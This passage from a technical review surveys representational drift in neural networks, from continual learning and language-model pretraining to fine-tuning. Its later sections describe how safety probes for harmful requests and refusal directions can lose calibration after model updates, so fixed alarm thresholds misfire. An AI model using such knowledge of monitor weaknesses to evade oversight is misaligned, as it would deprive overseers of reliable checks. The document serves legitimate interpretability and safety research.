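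These experiments show where suppressing change hurts performance, but they don't show that moving old representations is useful. With α at zero, β multiplies the whole update to the hidden layer, so lowering β has the same effect as lowering that layer's learning rate. A network that learns more slowly will do worse after a fixed amount of training.

Null-space learning is also hard to recognise from recordings. In *Continual learning in artificial neural networks as a computational framework*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2024) trained one group of networks on six small image tasks using Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which let the old readouts adapt. They trained a second group on the same tasks but kept the old readouts fixed and confined new learning to the null space of those readouts. In both groups, accuracy on the first task stayed high while the units' preferences changed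 and the correlations between old and new activity declined. None of the standard analyses from neuroscience reliably distinguished the groups.

Decoders fitted at one stage of training did poorly at other stages in both groups. This is surprising for the null-space group, because each of those networks had a fixed readout that still worked. The fitted decoders had evidently also relied on directions that this readout did not use. So an old decoder can fail even if the network's own readout did not have to change.

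### Does drift help later learning?

A pure change of coordinates cannot help a network learn its next task. Permuting the hidden units between two tasks, together with all their weights, changes the representation of every old input, often drastically. Gradient descent then takes the same steps with the units relabelled, so the network learns the next task exactly as well as it would have otherwise. The same is true of rotating the hidden layer of a linear network under plain SGD, if the new task's readout rotates too or starts from random weights with no preferred direction. Any benefit of drift must therefore come from something else that changes along with the coordinates, such as how many units are active or how far apart the inputs' representations are.

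Drift protected old memories in simulations by Natrajan and Fitzgerald, who cite this benefit against the common view that drift is only a by-product of correcting errors. But the silent and saturated neurons made new learning harder. Drift can evidently improve stability while reducing plasticity, the reverse of the trade-off that Si and Qin found.

The changing pool of excitable neurons could also make drift useful, by changing where new memories are stored. Ordinary artificial networks have no equivalent, because gradient descent updates every unit that affects the loss. So the proposal might be right about brains even if drift turned out to be useless in ResNet-18. Driscoll and colleagues suggest testing it by slowing drift in animals, for instance by controlling the excitability of chosen neurons, and checking whether behaviour becomes less flexible. Less flexible behaviour would support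 their view, but the result would face the same objection as the anchoring experiment if the intervention also disrupted learning directly.

To separate the two possibilities, Si and Qin call for experiments that vary drift while keeping retention, new-task performance and how far the weights move the same. In one version, researchers would train two groups of networks with replay and equally strong penalties. The penalty would hold responses to first-task images in place in one group, and responses to meaningless images that no task uses in the other. The researchers would then select networks from both groups that match on these three measures, remove the penalties, and train them all on the same new task. If the networks that had drifted more learned it faster, drift or something closely tied to it would be helping. If they learned it no faster than the others, drift would merely have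 accompanied the earlier learning.

A long sequence of tasks would make the test more demanding, because ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Researchers counter this loss by resetting some weights or adding noise. Van der Veldt and colleagues expect such methods to cause drift when combined with replay, but they regard that drift as a by-product. If they are right, the benefit of resetting weights should depend on how much plasticity it restores, and should stay the same when old representations drift less.

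## What keeps changing during the pretraining of language models

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Drift is hard to study during pretraining because a model's overall performance, measured by its average loss, usually keeps improving until the end. But a model masters some parts of the task early, and researchers can check whether the same units continue to handle those parts.

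The most detailed attempt is a preprint of November 2026 in which Wilam followed Python grammar through one training run of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model with about 1.5 billion weights. Programming languages suit the question because their grammar sometimes allows only one continuation. Python requires a colon after `for x in y`, for example, so a model can learn that position completely. Wilam used 35 checkpoints, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens of training, or roughly step 1,000 to step 485,000. The learning rate stayed constant throughout, so it cannot explain any slowdown in change.

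### Finding the units that carry a piece of grammar

Each of the model's 24 layers has 6,144 hidden units that apply a nonlinear step, for a total of 147,456. Most studies of language models call these units neurons. Wilam wanted to know which of them respond to a construct, his term for a piece of grammar such as the keyword `for`, the function `len` or a list comprehension. To distinguish these from units that respond to a word wherever it appears, such as "for" in a comment, he generated 720 prompts in which the construct plays its grammatical role and 720 in which its token appears outside that role. For each unit, he rescaled the activity by how much it ordinarily varies on other code, then subtracted the average for the second group from the average for the first.

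A construct's carrier set is the 5 percent of units (7,373) with the largest differences. The noise floor of 0.16 for turnover comes from two versions of the prompts. Both versions use the same eight basic code patterns per construct and differ only in the surrounding code, so the floor does not include the effect of choosing other patterns. Of 188 constructs, 169 passed a check that the model splits the prompts into tokens in a comparable way.

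### Three timescales

Behaviour settled first. Sixteen constructs have positions where the grammar forces or strongly limits the next token, and Wilam tracked the loss in 24 series of such positions. During the first 84 billion tokens, about 4 percent of the run, it fell in 15 of them. After that it fell in none, stayed flat in 20 and rose in four. (By the strictest of the criteria for flatness that he tried, it rose in 14.)

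The remaining loss was about 0.09 nats (natural-log units) where the grammar allows only one token, which corresponds to a 91 percent probability for the right token. After `for x`, where more than one continuation is legal, the loss was 0.55 to 0.59 nats. A predictor based only on how often each continuation occurs in the prompts would score 0.571, so the model had little left to learn there. The model did less well where the code reuses a name that the construct has introduced, with the loss falling from 6.0 to 2.5 nats and then levelling off well above the lowest possible value.

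The model's dependence on the carriers took longer to develop. To measure it, Wilam removed a construct's current carrier set and compared the rise in loss with the rise after removing random sets of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about a third. The growth after 84 billion tokens is less certain than these medians suggest. The 95 percent intervals at 84 billion tokens and at the end overlap almost completely (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70), and at both points only 8 of the 16 carrier sets did more damage than any of 320 random sets.

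The membership of the carrier sets never stabilized for any of the 169 constructs. The table gives the median turnover above the noise floor at fixed distances between checkpoints.

| Distance between checkpoints | Stretch of training | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | Up to 84 billion tokens | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | After 84 billion tokens | 0.40 | 0.30 |
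| 50,000–100,000 steps | After 84 billion tokens | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Change slowed at every distance, but at the last measurement almost half of the units in a carrier set still left it within 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Noise accounts for only about a third of that turnover. The result does not depend on the 5 percent cut-off. Wilam repeated the analysis with five other cut-offs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 units, and no construct settled at any of them. A comparison of all 147,456 responses without a cut-off showed the same gradual slowing.

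Only 14 percent of the units in the carrier sets at 84 billion tokens were still in them at the end of training. Removing these old sets at the end did 0.14 nats more damage than removing random sets (interval −0.01 to 0.42), so Wilam could not distinguish the two. He concludes that whichever units are currently in the set perform the function. His direct comparison supports this better, because removing the old sets did 0.28 nats less damage than removing the current ones. The old sets may still have had some effect. He could test only 14 constructs, and in 10 of them removing the old set did more damage than removing random sets did on average.

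The linear probes identified the constructs almost perfectly at the three checkpoints where Wilam ran them, although the carriers had changed in between. This is consistent with the stable loss, but the task was so easy for the probes that they could have scored this well even if a little information had disappeared.

### A prediction that failed

Before examining the checkpoints, Wilam wrote down a prediction that most carrier sets would settle, or stop changing, during the run. He also made nine predictions about when and in what order they would settle, and recorded a hash of the analysis plan so that any later edits could be detected. No construct settled. He judged that the data confirmed two of the nine predictions, refuted one and partly refuted another. He could not test the other five, mostly because they required a settling date.

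To check whether his rule could have missed settling, Wilam added artificial settling to the real turnover curves and measured how often the rule detected it. The rule detected abrupt settling in at least 99 percent of cases at every point in training he tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected gradual settling equally well up to 500 billion tokens, but never at 1 trillion or later. Some constructs could therefore have been settling gradually during the last three quarters of the run.

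The preregistration does not cover the corrected settling rule, because Wilam made the correction after seeing the data. He also tested the corrected rule's power on the same curves. One of its two forms was inconclusive for 159 of the 169 constructs, because any settling would have come in the last two checkpoints, too late to confirm. The turnover at fixed distances does not depend on this rule and is better evidence that the carriers were still changing.

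Wilam also reports four artefacts that he had to correct:

- Turnover is lower between checkpoints that are closer together, and the last checkpoints had only close neighbours to compare with. Twelve constructs therefore seemed to settle at the same moment, at 1.53 trillion tokens.
- In a short side branch of the run, the checkpoints were so close that all 169 constructs seemed to have settled at the first one.
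- Responses to 144 constructs seemed to grow, but only because he had divided them by the units' ordinary variation, which was shrinking. Without this rescaling, the responses to 148 constructs shrank.
- Dividing turnover by the number of steps made the rate of change look constant, because turnover does not grow in proportion to the number of steps. At fixed distances, the change clearly slowed.

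He deserves credit for looking for the cause of the false settling dates, since they would have supported his hypothesis. The study's main limits remain. It covers one run of one model, uses artificial prompts, and bases its claims about behaviour on 16 constructs. It also begins after the carrier sets had formed. At the first checkpoint, two sets from the same weights already overlapped by 0.84.

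### Units that come back

Units that left a carrier set often returned. Of about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, 57 percent were followed by a return, after a median absence of 10,000 steps. Of the comparison units that were outside the set at the same moment, only 17 percent later entered it. Yet no set as a whole re-formed, and for 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at every checkpoint was most similar to the set at the checkpoint just before or after it. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of units able to carry a construct, with a changing sample of them carrying it at any one time.

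Some returns would occur in any gradual random walk. A unit that has just left the set is usually still near the cut-off, so it needs a smaller change to return than a typical outsider does. In 92.5 percent of departures, the fall was larger than the difference between the two versions of the prompts, so measurement noise is not the explanation. But Wilam matched the comparison units only on being outside the set, not on how strongly they responded, and about a third of the departed units still ranked between the top 5 and the top 10 percent. A comparison with other units of the same rank would show whether former carriers are especially likely to return.

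In the one layer Wilam measured, the weights also moved less than they would in a random walk. With an optimiser of the Adam family, each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.0003. If the steps were independent, 25,000 of them would typically move it by 0.0003 × √25,000, or about 0.047. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the actual movement was 65 percent of the predicted distance early in the run and 30 percent late in the run. Successive steps therefore increasingly cancelled each other, and much of the late movement was probably fluctuation rather than drift. OpenCoder's developers do not say which optimiser they used, so the percentages are uncertain, but the decline does not depend on the choice of optimiser. The weights of carriers moved about as far as those of random units in the same layer.

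### Heads, units, edges and features

Other studies of pretraining track different internal parts of a model and choose them in different ways, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether those parts persist.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models match a verb to its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", during one training run of Pythia-1B and ten of the smaller Pythia-410M. Pythia-1B got 99 percent of the test pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 steps, and 95 percent at the end. Between those points, there were changes in which attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information from one token to another) it used for the task. At first, two heads in one of the last layers carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position of the verb, but by step 18,000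 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. In every run of Pythia-410M, at least one of the three most important heads at step 2,000 was no longer in the top three at the end, though the single most important head was the same in four of the ten runs.

During training, the model came to rely on far fewer units at the subject's position to choose the verb. Yao and colleagues ranked units by how much they supported the right verb, then counted how many of the top units they needed to produce two effects. Replacing these units' activity with its average had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping in their activity from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number had to move the prediction at least halfway to the other verb. In Pythia-1B, this took 555 units at step 2,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 31 at the end. Most of the units needed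 late in training had also been among those needed early on, and many of them switched to the new head as the dominant head changed.

*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports high turnover throughout training in the units that most helped OLMo-7B recall facts. Wang and colleagues scored units by how much they raised the probability of the right answer to 906 prompts, such as one asking for the country of a capital city, and compared the top 1 percent at neighbouring checkpoints. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either, peaked at 10.2 percent and had fallen to 4.9 percent by the end of training. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.5 percent. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on the same weights to estimate its noise, and their checkpoints appear to be further apart later in training,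 so part of the turnover, and of the fall in overlap, may come from the method.

Wang and colleagues found more stability in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The overlap there reached 44.2 percent, and they concluded that this architecture forms a stable core early in training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) gives reason to doubt how long such a core lasts. In that study, the correlation between the rankings of OLMoE's units was typically 0.94 for neighbouring checkpoints but only 0.34 for the first and last, so small changes had evidently accumulated. Units also reorganised within the experts while the distribution of tokens among experts hardly changed.

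Persistence is clearest for units that different models have in common. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from scratch. They called a unit universal if its activity correlated much more strongly with that of some unit in another copy than a random baseline would predict. About 5 percent of units qualified, and over 80 percent of these still qualified 100,000 steps later. A unit that switched from one universal function to another would still qualify, so this test does not show whether units keep the same function. The selection probably also favours stable units. If a single unit comes to perform the same function in every independent run, there may be few equally good ways to implement that function, and the other 95 percent of units may be freer to change.

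In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) traced circuits for semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. These circuits consist of nodes, which are components of the model, and edges, which connect them. Aljaafari and colleagues found that 28 nodes accounted for 89 to 92 percent of the measured contribution, and that the circuits emerged by gradual refinement. According to Wilam's summary of their Pythia-1B results, the 20 most important nodes had largely settled by step 5,000 at the latest, while edge strengths kept changing until the end.

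Learned features can persist even when every unit changes its role. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders, which describe the activity at several checkpoints with one shared list of features. A crosscoder learns a separate direction in activity space for each feature at each checkpoint, so a feature can count as the same one after its direction has rotated, much as a refitted decoder can still find information that has moved. In Pythia-1B, many of the features that mattered most for subject-verb agreement were important both at 4 billion tokens and at the end of training, at 286 billion. Others mattered at only one of these points, so new features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. The study covered only the middle layer.

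The sets are easier to compare if we state every result as the share of the earlier set that remains in the later one. For two sets of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of J, that share is 2J/(1 + J).

| What the study followed | Comparison | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Units that respond most to a Python construct (top 5%) | 50,000–100,000 steps apart, late in training | About 50%, with a noise ceiling of 84% |
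| Units most important for facts in OLMo-7B (top 1%) | Neighbouring checkpoints | 19% at the peak, 9% at the end |
| The same in OLMoE | Neighbouring checkpoints at the end | 61% |
| Units for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B | Step 2,000 to step 143,000 | At most 6% |
| The same | Step 18,000 to step 143,000 | 86% |
| Three most important heads for agreement in Pythia-1B | Step 2,000 to step 143,000 | One of three |
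| Universal units in GPT-2 Small | 100,000 steps apart | Over 80% |

The two rows on agreement units describe the same run. Nearly all the units in the early circuit dropped out, and the few that were left stayed. This counts as turnover or persistence depending on when the comparison starts.

Wilam argues that all these results are compatible because the studies measured different objects. This explanation is convincing for features, which can survive the replacement of the units that carry them, and for universal units, which are a small and unusual group. It is less convincing for the agreement circuit, where 86 percent of the units remained over 125,000 steps. Wilam points out that this circuit contains a few dozen units, while his carrier sets contain thousands. But size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since his own sets changed almost as much when he cut them to fewer than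 a thousand units.

The selection method may matter more. Yao and colleagues chose units by their effect on the output, while Wilam chose them by the strength of their response, which includes units that respond to a construct but have little effect on the output. However, Wang and colleagues also selected by effect, and in OLMo-7B no more than 19 percent of their units remained at the next checkpoint. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and distances between checkpoints, so the published results do not isolate the effect of the selection method. Applying both methods to the same checkpoints of one model would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

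### How the accounts of drift fare

Relabelling the units cannot explain everything that changed in OpenCoder. If units only exchanged roles, the overlap between the carrier sets of two constructs at the same checkpoint would stay constant, but it fell by more than its noise for 11,402 of 14,196 pairs of constructs. Other sets came to overlap more. The model uses different tokens for `for` in indented and unindented lines, and the carrier sets for these two tokens shared 44 percent of what the noise would allow at the first checkpoint and 59 percent at the end. The overlap also rose for the other 11 constructs with two such tokens. The relations among representations had therefore changed too, becoming organised less by token and more by grammatical role. Bayazit and colleagues describe a similar trend, in which more abstract grammatical features replaced detectors for particular tokens.

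The free random walk does worse. It predicts a steady rate of drift at a constant learning rate, whereas in OpenCoder the change kept slowing. The theory for the copying network also predicts slower drift for frequent inputs. Wilam found no such relationship. At 19 early checkpoints, the correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of its carriers that stayed had a median of −0.07, and late in training it was −0.03. (A pilot with 30 constructs had suggested +0.54.)

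There are reasons the theory might not fit. It describes a two-layer linear network trained with plain SGD. The frequencies are also only estimates from 253,398 public Python files, because OpenCoder's training data is not available, and the model learned from code in 607 languages, many of which also have loops. But the estimates do carry some information, because they predicted when the response to a construct would stop shrinking. If a construct was ten times as common, the response stopped shrinking after fewer tokens, by a factor of about 1.2.

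A noisy walk could also slow down because the weights grow, regardless of how much is left to learn. In the layer that Wilam examined, the overall size of the weights grew by 81 to 89 percent, so by the end a step of the same length was only a little over half as large relative to them. If what a unit responds to depends more on the direction of its weights than on their size, the same noise would change it less. This might explain part of the slower turnover, but not why the weights travelled a shorter distance.

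The evidence for directed drift is mixed. Several properties of the OpenCoder representations, including the strength of the response to most constructs, changed steadily while the loss at the tested positions was flat. For 90 constructs, the response eventually stopped weakening, mostly between 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, while the carriers of those constructs kept changing. Ratzon and colleagues expect a similar order, with directed drift followed by null drift. But Wilam did not measure curvature or the fraction of active units, so he did not test the link to flatness or to sparseness as they define it.

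The agreement circuit offers better support for a preference for sparse solutions. In one of the Pythia-410M runs, a sudden jump in the training loss spread the circuit over many more units without making the model worse at agreement. Further training made the circuit sparse again, and it ended with 30 units, none of them among the 12 that formed it at step 50,000. This resembles the experiment proposed earlier, which would move a settled network to a denser solution and see whether it returns to a sparse one. However, this is only one run, and the model was still learning. A circuit for one task can also shrink while just as many units in the model stay active.

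These results don't rule out that drift comes from learning other things. OpenCoder had mastered the forced positions by 84 billion tokens, but its loss on the training text as a whole was still falling, so updates for the rest of the text could have displaced the carriers. This would also explain why the change slowed at a constant learning rate, if there was less and less left to learn.

Wilam's direct tests of displacement gave weak results. Carriers turned over slightly more for constructs whose rivals' responses were growing (a rank correlation of 0.09, positive in 18 of 19 comparisons). But turnover did not depend on how quickly a layer's free units were running out, and units that belonged to many carrier sets changed least, although competition between constructs should make them change most. These tests cover only competition among the 169 Python constructs, a tiny part of what the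 model was learning.

Wilam favours the explanation that many sets of units can implement the same function and that training moves the model among them. This fits his data, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against it, since every account of drift assumes that a network has many equally good solutions. It also leaves open what moves the model from one solution to another and why the movement slows. He suggests that gradient noise moves the model within a region that gradually shrinks, but says that his data cannot show what shrinks it.

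### Training the same model twice

Wilam proposes separating noise from new learning by training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one, and saving checkpoints early enough to see the carriers form. OpenCoder's developers unintentionally ran a similar experiment. They trained a side branch from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens with a decaying rate, and carrier change slowed there for all 169 constructs. But they also changed the mix of training data when the branch began, so either the decaying rate or the new mix could have caused the slowdown.

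The comparison should use stretches of equal length in which the loss on the whole text falls by the same amount in both runs. Comparing the runs at the same step would not be enough, even with identical data, because the learning rate affects both the noise and how much the model learns. Over such stretches, the run with the higher learning rate should show more turnover if noise drives it, and about as much as the other run if new learning does. Several runs of each kind would be necessary because the details can vary considerably with the random seed, as they do in the Pythia models.

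A small model would allow a further test, because its loss can level off completely before the learning rate falls. Turnover that accumulated after the loss leveled off would be very unlikely to come from learning something new.

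## What fine-tuning changes when old abilities are kept

The objective stays the same throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, often for a new purpose, such as answering users' questions instead of continuing web text. Training no longer minimizes the old loss, so the weights stay near the old solution manifold only to the extent that the old and new tasks are compatible.

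Fine-tuning makes drift harder to identify because performance on an old ability may fall or rise. A change in the representation counts as drift only if researchers measured that performance before and after fine-tuning and found that it held. Studies of fine-tuning seldom include this check, because most are designed to explain a new behaviour or test whether an old tool still works. A probe that still works does not establish that the model kept the ability. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites research on compressed models in which a probe for harmful requests kept its AUC, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused them.

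### Abilities that fell, rose or held

Early studies of BERT, a transformer that processes text but does not generate it, found that fine-tuning left much of its internal representations intact. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, report that fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers and did not erase linguistic information. The depth of the change varied with the task. Learning to parse sentences altered most of the model, while learning to answer questions altered much less. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely kept the original arrangement of the data points. These results describe the information and geometry in BERT's representations and do not measure how well it still did its original task.

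*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained image model can lower its accuracy on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. The model needs a new output layer for the new task, and according to the paper's theory, training this layer together with the rest can distort the pretrained features. In tests on ten benchmarks, fitting the output layer first, with the other layers frozen, and then training the whole model gave better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

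Fine-tuning all the weights together can fit the new data but give wrong outputs on other inputs, even in a linear network with two inputs and one hidden unit. Suppose pretraining has set the hidden unit to h = x₁ + x₂, and the new task is to output this sum, but the fine-tuning data contains only the input (1, 0). If the readout weight starts at 0 and all the weights train together in small steps on squared error, the readout weight rises to 0.79 and the weight on x₁ to 1.27. Their product is 1, so the network fits its data. The weight on x₂ does not change, so the input (0, 1) still gives h = 1, but the output is 0.79 instead of 1. If the readout trains alone first, it reaches 1, which leaves no error to change the pretrained weights.

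A fall in performance can also exaggerate how much a network has lost. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that Davari and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring what a network has lost internally by the drop in a linear probe's accuracy. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), they used such probes to argue that representations are not fully forgotten even when task accuracy collapses. The same paper repeats van de Ven and colleagues' caution that a successful probe does not prove that meaningful knowledge of the task remains.

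Continued pretraining can cause forgetting too. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, taught four language models facts about concepts with invented names, then trained the models on other data. For each concept they traced a circuit, the set of connections that preserves at least 70 percent of the model's performance on that concept. The circuits became denser as the model learned. During the later training they briefly became even denser, then became sparser as the model forgot the facts. Performance had improved more on concepts with denser circuits, but the model also forgot more about them afterwards (rank correlations of about 0.45 for both).

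In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-2 Large on each concept together with 100 others. The model gave the right answers an average probability of 0.575 when the other concepts were the most similar available, and 0.759 when they were the least similar. This fits the earlier calculation for a linear layer, in which an update for one input moves the representation of another in proportion to their inner product.

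In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on mathematics got better at tracking which entity has which attribute, but still used mostly the same circuit. The original model's circuit, run inside the fine-tuned models, even outperformed the full original model. The gain came mainly from better handling of information about the entity's position. By the definition, this is learning rather than drift, although the model learned by improving parts it already had.

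The clearest cases in which networks kept their performance on earlier tasks still come from experiments that trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks. Most recent evidence on language models concerns whether readouts made on one model still work on its successor.

### Probes and steering directions from the base model

Tsatsos found that probes for unsafe requests kept nearly the same AUC in a base model's successors, although the direction separating unsafe from safe requests had rotated. Under distillation, 38 control directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety. The angle of rotation also predicted the change in AUC poorly. In the four distilled models, the direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees and AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010, while the two smallest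 rotations, both of 17 degrees, accompanied gains of 0.006 and 0.027.

Besides rotating the representations, fine-tuning made the two kinds of request slightly easier to separate. A new probe trained on a successor always scored higher than the base model's probe did on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. A pure rotation should have left this score about the same.

Even so, a fixed alarm threshold may stop working. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the base models, and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled ones. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, the largest rise in false alarms was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, again with almost no change in AUC. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1 percent of them lies 2.3 standard deviations above their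 mean. If all scores then rose by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold would flag 15 percent of harmless prompts.

In 57 of 63 cases for which the researchers had registered predictions, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores after the update accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5.

Duan's old probes also often lost AUC, and Duan tested whether the way the model was served could be responsible. Fine-tuning had added small weight matrices to the model, and Duan compared keeping them separate with merging them into the original weights. Almost exactly the same probes failed either way, so the cause was the change in the weights. Retraining a behaviour did not always break the related probe. Fine-tuning for safety left one set of probes for unsafe requests (the "refusal-compliance" probes) comparatively stable, while fine-tuning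 to remove personal information did the most damage to the probes that detect such information.

Steering adds a direction to the model's activity to change what the model does. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in base and post-trained models and still worked for steering when transferred. The refusal direction differed between them and transferred only to a limited extent. This need not contradict the stability of Duan's refusal-compliance probes, because their labels separate unsafe prompts from safe ones and do not record whether the model refused. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to unsafe requests while leaving how it detects them largely unchanged.

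### Features that only seem new

A probe tests for one property, chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of many thousands. The crosscoders that Bayazit and colleagues used for checkpoints can also compare two models, giving each feature one direction in each model. Both methods give a broader view than a probe of what fine-tuning changes, but both can also show changes that aren't real.

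In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the matching chat models. Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of activity that the autoencoders failed to explain by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 percent. The features learned from the base models therefore still described the chat models fairly well.

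The set of active features changed much more. Galichin and colleagues compared the two models on identical web text and selected the tokens for which the models' activity differed most, about 13 to 17 percent of the total. On these tokens, the Jaccard overlap between the active features was 0.1 to 0.5, so 18 to 67 percent of the base model's active features were also active in the chat model. These figures probably overstate the change for text in general, since they cover only the tokens where the models differed most. In one chat model, features that had become active on harmful requests helped to cause its refusals. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. They call this feature drift, a term that does not require performance to stay the same.

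In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, on one task at a time and compared its activity before and after on held-out examples of the same task. The cosine similarity between before and after, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was very different for the raw activity than for the features of an autoencoder trained on the original model. The table shows a late layer, where this difference was greatest.

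| Fine-tuning task | Raw activity after 400 examples | Raw activity after 2,000 | Features after 400 | Features after 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |

Both measures can mislead. If an input's activity changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the raw cosine is still 0.99 because the large first number dominates it, even though two features read from the second and third numbers would have swapped completely. Tsatsos declined to interpret raw cosines because a few very large values dominate the residual stream.

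Autoencoders can instead overstate how much a model has changed. The ones Chopra used set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 turns the feature off, although the model has hardly changed. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activity would show how far the feature similarity falls because of the threshold alone. Even without this artefact, the changes would not count as drift, because Chopra measured them on the tasks the model was learning.

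In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced a related problem in crosscoders to the training loss. The usual loss penalises each feature's activity multiplied by the combined length of its directions in the two models. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

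The same loss can also split a shared concept in two. Suppose a concept has activity f and a direction of length 1 in both models. If the crosscoder represents it as one shared feature, the penalty is f × (1 + 1) = 2f. If it uses one base-only feature and one chat-only feature, the penalty is f + f = 2f. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared description.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B by checking how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activity. Most of the 3,176 features that the usual crosscoder labeled chat-only were also present in the base model. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem.

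About 40 percent of the chat-only features from the improved crosscoder respond mainly to the tokens that mark the start and end of a user's message or the model's reply. Ordinary web text does not contain these tokens, so these features provide little evidence about whether old representations changed. Minder and colleagues also warn that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, a distinction needed to test the conclusion of Galichin and colleagues.

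### Training length, learning rate and low-rank updates

Representation change does not grow in proportion to the length of fine-tuning. In a free random walk, the squared angle would have grown fivefold between Chopra's measurements at 400 and 2,000 examples, and so would 1 minus the cosine, which is about half the squared angle when angles are small. In the raw activity of the late layer, 1 minus the cosine grew by only 25 to 38 percent, so most of the change happened in the first fifth of the training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports an even earlier plateau. When all the weights were free to change, movement along directions for seven character traits stopped growing by step 10 in all four architectures tested. This looks more like a quick adjustment to a new objective than continuing drift.

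The amount of drift also depends on the kind of training. Tsatsos compared activations on the same prompts before and after training, and found cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation on 800,000 examples but at least 0.9998 after reinforcement learning alone. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after representations drift.

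The effect of the learning rate is harder to isolate because these studies differ in many other ways. Chopra used a rate of 0.00002, a fifteenth of the rate in OpenCoder's pretraining. If the cubic law for the copying network applied, drift from sampling noise would be about 3,400 times slower at the lower rate. The law may well not hold for a transformer with a different optimiser, but the calculation is another reason to attribute most of the early change to the new objective rather than noise.

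Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrix W and adds a product BA, where B has only r columns and r is called the rank. For any input x, the added term BAx is a combination of those r columns. Duan used a rank of 16, far below the thousands of dimensions in a typical model's residual stream, yet 43 percent of the old probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC. The rank limits the number of directions in which one matrix can change its output, but not the size of the change. Changes from many layers also add up in the residual stream, and the nonlinear steps between them mix their effects.

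Duan did not test full fine-tuning, so the benchmark cannot show whether LoRA protects old readouts better than full fine-tuning does. The probes in Tsatsos kept working through much longer training, but they were trained on the same collection of prompts as Duan's refusal-compliance probes, which were also fairly robust. The refusal-compliance probes lost at least 0.05 in 8 percent of all tests, or at most 12 percent of the fine-tuning tests if every such loss occurred there. Duan's other probes for harmful requests, trained on a different collection, lost that much in 36 percent of all tests. The choice of prompts could therefore explain the better results in Tsatsos just as well as the kind of fine-tuning.

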